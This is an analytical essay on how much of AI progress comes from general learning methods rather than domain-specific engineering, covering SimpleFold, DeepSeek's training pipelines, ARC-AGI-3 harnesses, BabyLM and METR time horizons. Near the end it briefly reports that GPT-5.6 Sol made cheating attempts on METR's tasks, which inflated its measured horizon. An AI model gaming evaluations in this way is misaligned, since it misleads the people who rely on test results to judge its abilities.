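Protein folding is a better test of built-in knowledge, because the leading specialised system, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, has so much of it built into its network. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the positions of its atoms from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 2 relies on three ideas about proteins.

AlphaFold 2 first looks up related proteins from other species and lines them up. If two positions far apart in the chain keep changing together, they probably touch in the folded shape. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates each entry using the entries that link the pair to a third amino acid. If A is 4 units from B and B is 3 from C, then A can't be more than 7 from C, and these triangle updates give the network a way to keep its guesses consistent. They take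 a lot of computation, since a chain of 500 amino acids has 250,000 ordered pairs and each pair has about 500 possible third amino acids.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, a project at Apple, left out all three and used ordinary transformer blocks. Their model learns in the way that many image generators do. Training mixes the true coordinates $x$ of the atoms with random noise $\epsilon$:

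$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

The network takes $x_t$ and the amino acid sequence as input and learns to predict the direction $x - \epsilon$, which leads from the noise to the true shape. Suppose an atom belongs at 10 and the noise puts it at 2. A quarter of the way along, at t = 0.25, it is at 4. The correct direction is 10 − 2 = 8, and moving at that speed for the remaining three quarters adds 6 and brings the atom to 10. To fold a new protein, the model starts with pure noise and takes many small steps, each in the direction it predicts. Some earlier designs guaranteed that a rotated protein would be treated as the same protein, but this model has to learn that by training on randomly rotated copies.

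The researchers tested it on two standard sets of proteins, CAMEO22 and the harder CASP14. The score below measures how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.611 |

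SimpleFold comes within 3 per cent of AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is far behind on the harder one. ESMFold is a more informative comparison because it also does without the related proteins but, unlike SimpleFold, keeps a table of pairs. SimpleFold does slightly worse than ESMFold on one set and slightly better on the other. This suggests that the table matters less than people had thought, and that much of AlphaFold 2's lead on hard proteins comes from the evolutionary information. But the models also differ in their training data, so this is only a guess.

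Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, especially on the harder proteins. Going from 100 million weights to 3 billion raised the CASP14 score by 0.109. If another thirtyfold increase did the same again, a model with 90 billion weights would reach about 0.83, still a little short of AlphaFold 2. (The largest version also had more training data, so size alone may not account for the whole gain.)

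SimpleFold does have an advantage where a protein has more than one shape. Many proteins change shape when another molecule attaches, and SimpleFold can generate different shapes from different noise. On a test of such before-and-after pairs, it scored 0.893, against 0.864 for AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 adapted to produce several shapes. But after both models had trained on simulations of proteins' constant small movements, AlphaFlow did better on most measures of those movements.

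SimpleFold is built from ordinary neural-network blocks, but other parts of the system are less general. It processes the sequence with ESM2, a language model that other researchers had trained on proteins, and part of its loss measures the distances between neighbouring atoms. Most importantly, the largest version was trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which only around 160,000 came from laboratory experiments. The rest were predictions by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2.

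SimpleFold therefore learned mostly from the predictions of specialised systems. It shows that a network doesn't need built-in triangle updates if it can train on millions of good examples, but in 2020 those examples couldn't have been produced without a system like AlphaFold 2. A fairer comparison would train both designs only on experimental structures. If SimpleFold then fell much further behind, it would mean that AlphaFold 2's built-in knowledge had made up for missing data, as inductive biases usually do.

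### Where data or a score is missing

General methods have most clearly displaced specialised ones where attempts take little effort to make and score. A game program can play against itself repeatedly, and the rules determine who won. Hidden tests mark a competition program in seconds, and every FrontierMath problem has a final answer to compare. Olympiad proofs are a partial exception because people have to mark them, but each contest requires only six. Protein folding has an exact measure of success but few experiments, and the specialised method kept its lead on hard cases.

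Tables of data, such as a bank's loan records, suit a general learner in one respect, because you can score it clearly by hiding some rows and checking its predictions. But one table may have only a few hundred rows, and its columns have nothing to do with those in the next table. The usual specialised method is boosted trees. To predict the price of a house, the first small tree might check only whether it has more than three bedrooms, and predict £250,000. A second tree learns to predict the first tree's errors, perhaps by adding £40,000 for houses near a station. Hundreds more trees each correct a little of the remaining error. The method works equally well whether a column is in pounds or metres, and it learns quickly from small tables.

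The best-known challenger is TabPFN, a transformer that its developers pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. You give it all the labelled rows together with a new one, and it fills in the missing label without changing its weights, much as Chinchilla picked up the patterns in a photograph it was compressing. The artificial tables make up for the shortage of real data, but only as far as they resemble real tables. Unlike boosted trees, TabPFN also compares every labelled row with every other, which takes a million comparisons for 1,000 rows and a trillion for a million rows, so a method like this is most promising for small tables. I'd also hesitate to call it general in the sense of this debate, because although it replaces a separate model for each table, it can't read a sentence.

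Data is hard to collect in robot control, and success is hard to score. A robot's joint angles can be turned into tokens as easily as pixels can, so the format of the data is not an obstacle. The time needed to collect it is a bigger problem. MuZero played each Atari game for the equivalent of about ten years in 12 hours of training. Collecting that much experience in 12 hours from real machines would take about 7,700 robots working at once, and they would break things as they learned. A simulator can run faster than real time, but it has to model details such as the friction of a wet plate accurately, or the robot will learn to handle plates that behave differently from real ones.

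Scoring a robot's work is just as hard. A program can tell whether a chess game is over, but it can't easily tell whether a shirt is folded well enough or a kitchen is tidy, so a person has to judge, or another model that will sometimes be wrong. For a factory arm that repeats one movement, engineers can write down the equations of motion and calculate the forces directly, without training data. A learned controller is more useful in a kitchen, where nobody can write the equations for everything the robot might have to pick up, but data and scores are also hardest to get there.

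## How much domain-specific engineering today's general systems contain

General models now win contests that specialised programs used to win, but a sceptic can reply that the specialised work continues. People who would once have written a geometry solver now collect geometry problems, write programs that mark the answers, and train a general model on both. On this view, domain-specific engineering still accounts for most practical progress, even though the learning algorithm gets the credit.

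"Dominates" could refer to money, labour or measured improvement, and the answer may differ for each. For example, a developer could spend nine tenths of its budget on computing, while most of its model's improvement at legal tasks comes from exercises written by a few hundred lawyers.

### Money and labour

The clearest figures are for money. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to estimate what Anthropic spent in 2025.

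| Anthropic's expenses, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | 42% |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion | 28% |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | 30% |

(The total rests on the company's own projections from that December, so the final figures may differ a little.)

The last row includes salaries, offices and data, so Anthropic can't have spent all of it on work in particular fields. Even if it had, that would be 30 per cent of the total. Some of the computing also goes on training in particular fields, but the $4.1 billion covers training of every kind. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes unusually detailed reports on its models, gives a rough idea of how much of that training is for particular fields. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the computing budget for post-training at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining.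 At exactly 10 per cent, post-training would take one eleventh of the two combined.

Training environments have become a large expense. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That is about a tenth of the company's total spending in 2025, though it may not have spent that much on them.

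Developers also pay outside companies for expert examples and judgments. Scale AI was long one of the largest of these companies. The newsletter SemiAnalysis puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while the press feature *Feeding the machine* gives $870 million, apparently for the same year. Some of that money paid for general judgments, such as which of two replies people prefer, so neither figure measures domain-specific work alone.

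Labour is harder to count, because much of it happens outside the laboratories. To train a model to use a computer, for example, someone has to build working copies of websites for it to practise on. SemiAnalysis describes this as rote software engineering, slow enough that the laboratories have outsourced much of it. If a contractor costs $50 an hour (a made-up figure), a billion dollars buys 20 million hours, or a year's work from 10,000 people. Domain-specific work could take most of the labour but only a small share of the money, because chips cost so much more than people.

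### Choosing what the model reads

Pretraining uses the same objective for every kind of text, but people choose the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens used to train the successor to DeepSeek-V3.2. The developers filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk from templates, kept mathematics and programming as core parts of the collection, and prioritized long documents such as scientific papers. They also included more text in other languages and, in a middle stage of training, added data on agents to improve the model's coding.

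Removing junk pages from the training data should help with any subject, so it is hardly domain-specific. The emphasis on mathematics and code favors particular fields, and it affects what the model can learn later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that an earlier base model was trained on a lot of both, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Reinforcement learning may add almost nothing in a field that pretraining covered thinly, even with a perfect grader, because the model rarely produces a success for training to reinforce. If a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 15 per cent. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent, and nearly all the computing is wasted.

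### Building environments and graders

DeepSeek-V3.2 practised on about 85,000 tasks in which the model had to use tools.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebook |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Artificial |

Each row needed its own process for producing training cases. For software repair, the developers collected bug reports from the website GitHub, along with the changes that fixed the bugs. An AI agent then set up each program so that it would run. The developers kept a case only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't cause any other test to fail. During training, the model is given the faulty program and the report, and its repair is graded by running the tests.

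For web search, one agent researched an obscure subject and wrote a question about it. Several others tried to answer it, and another checked the results. A question entered the collection only if its official answer was right and every attempt was wrong, so every question in it was hard for the models of the time.

The general tasks are the most varied, with 1,827 environments. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. A short program can check a plan immediately, but there are many possible plans. If each city has 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 15 attractions, there are 10 × 20 × 19 × 15 = 57,000 ways to fill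 one day and nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to fill three, before choosing the cities.

An AI agent gathered the data for these environments, wrote the tools, invented the tasks and wrote the programs that checked the solutions. The developers discarded any task that the model failed in all 100 attempts. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 12 per cent at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62 per cent.

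Much of this is domain-specific engineering, since a test for a software repair can't be used to grade a travel plan. But people designed four pipelines to generate the 85,000 exercises instead of writing each one. DeepSeek's platform for running such tasks is more general still. It handles hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments at once, and a developer can switch between simple function calls and full virtual machines by changing one setting.

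Essays and advice are harder for a program to mark than travel plans. Developers usually had people compare many answers, then trained a separate model to imitate their judgments by giving each answer a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its developers dropped these scoring models. Instead, the model being trained also marks answers against a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its marking. The report says this works better and needs very few human judgments, although people still have to decide what a good answer in each field should contain.

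### Training specialists and merging them

DeepSeek uses one update rule for all of these fields. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts and $A_i$ is the resulting advantage. If one attempt in four is right and earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, so training makes the choices in the right attempt more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The rule works the same way for algebra and hotel bookings. But DeepSeek adjusted its settings by field. A penalty normally stops the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself, and the developers found that the model could do better at mathematics with a weak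 penalty or none.

Before training the final DeepSeek-V3.2 model, DeepSeek trained copies of one pretrained model as specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, software repair and web search, with further training for writing and ordinary questions. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model, a process called distillation. According to the paper *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained on these examples performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and a final round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of fields eliminated the difference.

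For DeepSeek-V4, the developers replaced the mixed round with a different kind of distillation, using more than ten specialists as teachers. The student writes its own answer, and a teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to every possible token at each point. Training reduces the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

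Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probabilities and $\pi_{E_i}$ is those of teacher $i$. The weight $w_i$ reflects how important that teacher's field is, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gives each 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. When the student reaches 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04. As in pretraining, the student gets a correction at every token.

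The finished model is one network with one set of weights, which meets the most demanding sense of "one algorithm". But people decided how to divide human skills into fields and trained a separate specialist model as the teacher for each field. The training process therefore looks a little like Minsky's society of specialists, though the finished model does not. The specialists are also different from the "experts" inside the network, which are small blocks. Most layers of the larger V4 model have 384 of these blocks and learn which six to use for each token.

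The division may be partly a convenience, since it lets teams work at the same time. But *DeepSeek-V4* also says that training on a mixture of fields often worsens performance, and that its new method largely avoids this. DeepSeek's previous report praised mixed training for balancing the fields and preventing the model from forgetting old ones. The company changed its method within one generation, so combining many skills in one network still seems to need a lot of trial and error.

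### Whether training in one field helps in others

If training in each field improved only that field, a general model would be little more than a bundle of specialised ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports an experiment on whether training carries over to new tasks. The developers took a version of the model that had learned from examples but hadn't yet had reinforcement learning, and trained it only on the artificial general tasks. They then tested it on three sets of tool-using problems in environments where it had never practised. One set simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, and the other two involve real software services.

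The model improved substantially on all three, but a comparison model whose reinforcement learning had covered only code and web search did not. So practice on a wide variety of small tasks apparently helped a model to rebook a flight when practice at repairing software didn't. There were 4,417 of these small tasks, only about 5 per cent of the tasks in the table.

Sceptics of a single learning algorithm can cite the failure of code and search training to carry over, while supporters can cite the general benefit from training on only a few varied tasks. But the tests and the successful training both involved calling tools to satisfy a list of requirements, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training on travel planning would help with medical diagnosis. The experiment also comes from one company, and the models it compared may have differed in other ways.

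DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is an experimental version trained only on reasoning problems and allowed to reason for longer. It solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 world finals for university programmers and scored 492 out of 600 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, both at gold-medal level. According to the report, this took no training aimed at the contests, though programming was one of the fields in which DeepSeek had trained specialist models. For olympiad proofs, however, the developers added data and a reward method from a separate project on mathematical proof, and used software that had the model check and revise each proof repeatedly.

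Work on a single field can also still improve smaller models. *QUEST* (2026) describes a group of open models that answer difficult questions by searching for sources and writing reports with citations. The largest has about 35 billion weights. Its developers at Ohio State University say it did best overall among recent open-weight agents across eight tests, and that it approached or beat commercial ones. They used artificial research tasks, rules for managing the model's memory, and training in several stages, much the same recipe that DeepSeek used to make specialists in other fields.

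### General and task-specific harnesses

Some of the engineering is in the harness, the software around the model, rather than in the model's weights. A harness can add task-specific help, such as a strategy for one game, or general help, such as a way to handle conversations that get too long.

DeepSeek-V3.2 can process at most 128,000 tokens at once. On BrowseComp, a test for agents that search the web, more than 20 per cent of the problems needed more than that. The developers tried a simple rule that deletes all the earlier searches and their results when the space is 80 per cent full, then lets the model continue. This raised the score from 51.4 to 67.6 per cent. Summarising the deleted material instead raised it only to 60.2 per cent. The rule uses no knowledge of any subject, so the 16-point gain came from general engineering.

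A harness makes less difference when the model already has what the task requires. On a standard test of software repair, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 per cent under several harnesses. For its successor, the developers used a harness with just two tools, one for typing commands and one for editing files.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded, is the best place to see the difference between general and task-specific help. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. A player might press a key, notice that a block has moved, and gradually work out that matching two shapes completes the level. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person:

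$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions that a typical successful person took on the level, and $a$ is the number the model took. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent for that level. If the model needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best general model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In a small preview competition the year before, a network designed for the games had scored 12.58 per cent by learning which actions would change the screen. (The games were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.)

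According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can get a misleadingly high score by preparing a system either for particular games or for games of this kind in general. As an extreme example of preparing for particular games, the foundation released a harness that gets 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying recordings of people solving them. It would be useless on any other game. The foundation therefore bases its official scores on private games designed to differ from the public ones.

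The foundation also tested how well a harness carries over to games it was not built for. Researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University let the model write small programs to look up information from its earlier moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it.

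The researchers had worked with three games. Their harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game, TR87, and not at all to another. The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, which seems too strong given the result on TR87. The better conclusion is that nobody could have known in advance which games the harness would help with.

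OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports a large gain from settings that were not specific to games. They let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress the record when it got too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

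The foundation tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published the results on the same day in September. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

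| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the second harness and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Its best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

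Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about 55 points more than Sol. At maximum effort, switching to a harness that keeps earlier reasoning added another 36 points. Neither gain required anyone to put knowledge of the games into a harness, and keeping earlier reasoning would be just as useful in a long programming session.

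With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own task-specific tools for one game, starting with a maze solver and then adding programs to handle combat and moving guards.

The remaining doubt is whether models were trained on similar tasks. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard code numbers for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. A model could similarly have been trained on artificial games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, which would be hard to detect from its benchmark score. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra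 is generally intelligent.

### Which parts of the engineering last

Supporters of a single learning algorithm can reply that all this work now goes into training one learner. A specialised chess program from the 1990s did not help with translation, whereas DeepSeek's practice platform, update rule and distillation method are used for every field. Developers can also reuse a training environment for later generations of models, which spreads the cost of building it.

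Under DeepSeek's update rule, an environment stops being useful once a model reliably solves its tasks. If the model solves a task in all four of its attempts, every reward is 1, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing more from that task. As models improve, people or automated systems have to produce harder tasks.

Later systems have often dropped the hand-made parts of earlier ones. In 2020, the winner of the first large ARC-AGI competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written. Four years later, neural networks that adjusted their weights on each puzzle's own examples had raised the best competition score to 53.5 per cent. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, outside researchers added step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1. OpenAI's o3 also did without most of the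 hand-made contest strategy that had helped o1-ioi. DeepSeek used to need a separate small model for decisions such as whether to search the web, but DeepSeek-V4 makes these decisions itself.

Even contestants with a strong incentive to add parts to their systems have sometimes done better without them. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in that year's competition that had its best run with all the extra parts its author had built around an open model switched off. The author also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the official score, which makes it hard to tell which parts are worth keeping.

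But developers also keep adding parts. DeepSeek went from specialists in six main fields to more than ten teachers. DeepSeek-V4 can draw on a million tokens, nearly eight times as many as before, yet its developers still used the rule about deleting old searches when they tested it on BrowseComp. Even when a particular part becomes unnecessary, the total amount of engineering may not fall, because people move on to tasks that the new model can almost do.

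The claim that domain-specific engineering dominates is therefore weakest for spending, most of which goes to computing. It may well be true of labour, especially if you count the contractors. Whether it is true of measured improvement depends on the field. On ARC-AGI-3, a better general model and general memory management produced most of the visible gains. In tool use, DeepSeek's model improved only after its developers had built suitable practice tasks, and training it in code and search did not produce the same improvement.

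A single learner can acquire each of these skills, but people still choose most of the fields, find or generate the practice material, and decide what counts as success. This human work matters most when pretraining included little about a field and no program can check the answers.

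## What general learning systems still lack

If a general learning method were enough for general intelligence, its failures should shrink as developers add data and computing power, but several remained in late 2026. Large models learn from far more words than any child hears, and they keep almost nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it. They are unreliable on long tasks and weaker at work that no program can grade. Robots that run on similar networks struggle in unfamiliar surroundings.

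Any of these failures could come from the learning algorithm, missing data or unfinished engineering. If data is the problem, the same learner should improve once it gets the missing data. If engineering is the problem, a better harness should fix the failure without changing the weights. A fault in the algorithm is harder to prove, but the best sign would be a failure that persists after both fixes while a different learner succeeds with the same data.

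### Learning from fewer words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) gives the limits for the two main tracks as 10 million and 100 million words, and notes that large models typically train on trillions. A child who hears 23,000 words a day reaches 100 million by the age of twelve. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 32 trillion tokens, which is about 24 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word, or 240,000 times as many as that child has heard.

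This ratio exaggerates the difference. The model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and many languages, and a model that knew only what a twelve-year-old knows might need only a small part of it. The child also sees and handles the things people talk about, gets answers to questions, and inherits whatever evolution built in.

BabyLM allows a cleaner comparison between learners, because everyone gets the same number of words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. In the 2025 challenge, the best entry on standard language tests in the 10-million-word track was a masked model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. An ordinary model has to predict the same words each time it goes through a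 sentence. A masked model usually gets a new exercise, because the hidden words are chosen at random on every pass. If two words are hidden in a ten-word sentence, for example, there are 45 possible pairs. The winner also adjusted its choice of hidden words during training. Other strong entries combined masking with next-word prediction, or used a masked version of the method behind many image generators.

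All of these entries changed the training objective, so at least some of the gap between models and children probably comes from the algorithm, but it is hard to say how much because the contest ranks the entries against each other. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, a model's inductive bias largely determines what it learns. The text also isn't exactly what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first challenge's text was suited to a child's development, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. The main contest was also limited to English until the 2026 edition, which *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced as multilingual.

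A better experiment would train a network on continuous recordings of what several children saw and heard. If the network learned to talk roughly as well as the children, that would show that learning systems had lacked the right kind of data. If it fell far behind, the children must have had a better algorithm, a better starting point or the benefit of acting on the world, and further experiments would have to determine which of these mattered.

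Poor sample efficiency in pretraining may also matter less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so a model that learned slowly from text can still learn a new game quickly. A developer pretrains a model once, so the inefficiency recurs only if the model can't retain what it learns afterwards.

### Learning without forgetting

Training a network on something new can damage what it already knows, because many skills share the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, and its output is the sum of each input times its weight. It has learned that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 1. Now it has to learn that inputs of 1 and 0 should also give 1, but they currently give 0.5. Gradient descent raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second alone, because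 the second input is 0. The network now gets the new case right, but its output for the old one is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 1.

Weights of 1 and 0 would get both cases right, and the network would find them if its training alternated between the cases. So the network could fit both, and it stopped getting the old case right only because the new data contained no examples of it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: replaying old examples, penalising changes to important weights, and adding new capacity for each new task. But the old data may no longer be available, a strong penalty also makes new things harder to learn, and a network that grows with every task needs more and more memory and computation.

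Some of the forgetting may have a simple cause. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models while training them on new text, to locate the forgetting. Much of it was in the output embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to score each possible next token. Tokens that rarely appeared in the new text were affected most. If you train a model on Korean, for example, many English tokens are almost never the right answer, and their numbers drift. A one-line change to the update rule removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in all seven stable configurations. Adding replay raised the figure to 80 per cent in one case. Repairing the drifted numbers after training reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting.

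That looks more like a flaw in a standard recipe than a limit on what networks can do, although it applies mainly when the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary. Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, addressed a different case, where only a few old examples are still available. They had the original model generate similar inputs and record its answers. During training, their method shrinks any update that would conflict with those answers. In tests with five language models and four benchmarks, this reduced forgetting more than existing methods did.

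In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts one at a time. How well it retained an early fact depended on the data used to teach later ones, whichever training method they used. Even when the model no longer gave the right answer, its probabilities still showed a trace of the fact, so some "forgotten" knowledge may still be stored but hard to retrieve.

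Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged after its initial training, so it can't forget what it learned. The system in *DYNA* (2026) instead stores new facts in a database outside the model. A long context window also helps for a while. DeepSeek-V4's million-token window holds about 750,000 words, roughly what the child in the earlier example hears in a month.

Notes work well for a fact, such as a client's preference for morning meetings, but less well for a skill, such as riding a bicycle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI test in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could write down the lessons they had learned from a complex board game but didn't improve even after 30 trials.

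To find out why, researchers could train a copy of each model on records of its own 30 games. If the copy played better, the games contained useful lessons that the model hadn't gotten from its notes. If it didn't, better storage alone would probably not help, because the model hadn't extracted the lessons. In a harder test, researchers would teach the model facts and skills over a year, deleting the old data as they went.

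### Long tasks and reliability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. The scale is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each model attempts a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

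Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 50 and 80 per cent time horizons on METR's original tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On the fitted curve, the model has a 71 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one, so success falls fairly slowly with length. But the model fails on many tasks that are short for a person.

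METR later added more long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these newer figures, read from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 | 70 minutes |
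| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 | 3.1 hours |

Both horizons nearly quadrupled between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The models became more reliable, but the gap between the two measures hardly narrowed. Opus 4.5's 80 per cent figure rose from 27 to 49 minutes without any change to the model, because METR changed the tasks and corrected an error in its curve-fitting.

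METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, so small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success would also lower the estimate, to 9 hours, even though the model would have done better. This is because fewer failures on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent sooner.

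Cheating can make the results even less certain. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5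 hours.

Some work needs far more than 80 per cent reliability. METR (2026) says that certain tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The formula would put Opus 4.5's 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds, but that estimate is not trustworthy. METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure reliability at that level.

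METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were random slips, the harness could fix most of them with repeated attempts and a good checker, because three independent attempts at a 50 per cent task succeed at least once 87.5 per cent of the time. But retrying helps only with the mixed tasks. If the agent's chance on those was 50 per cent, three attempts with a perfect checker would raise its overall success only from 50 to about 62 per cent. To succeed on the tasks it always failed, the agent would need abilities it lacked, which could come from more training data or a better algorithm. Repeating the analysis with each new model would show whether these consistent failures are disappearing.

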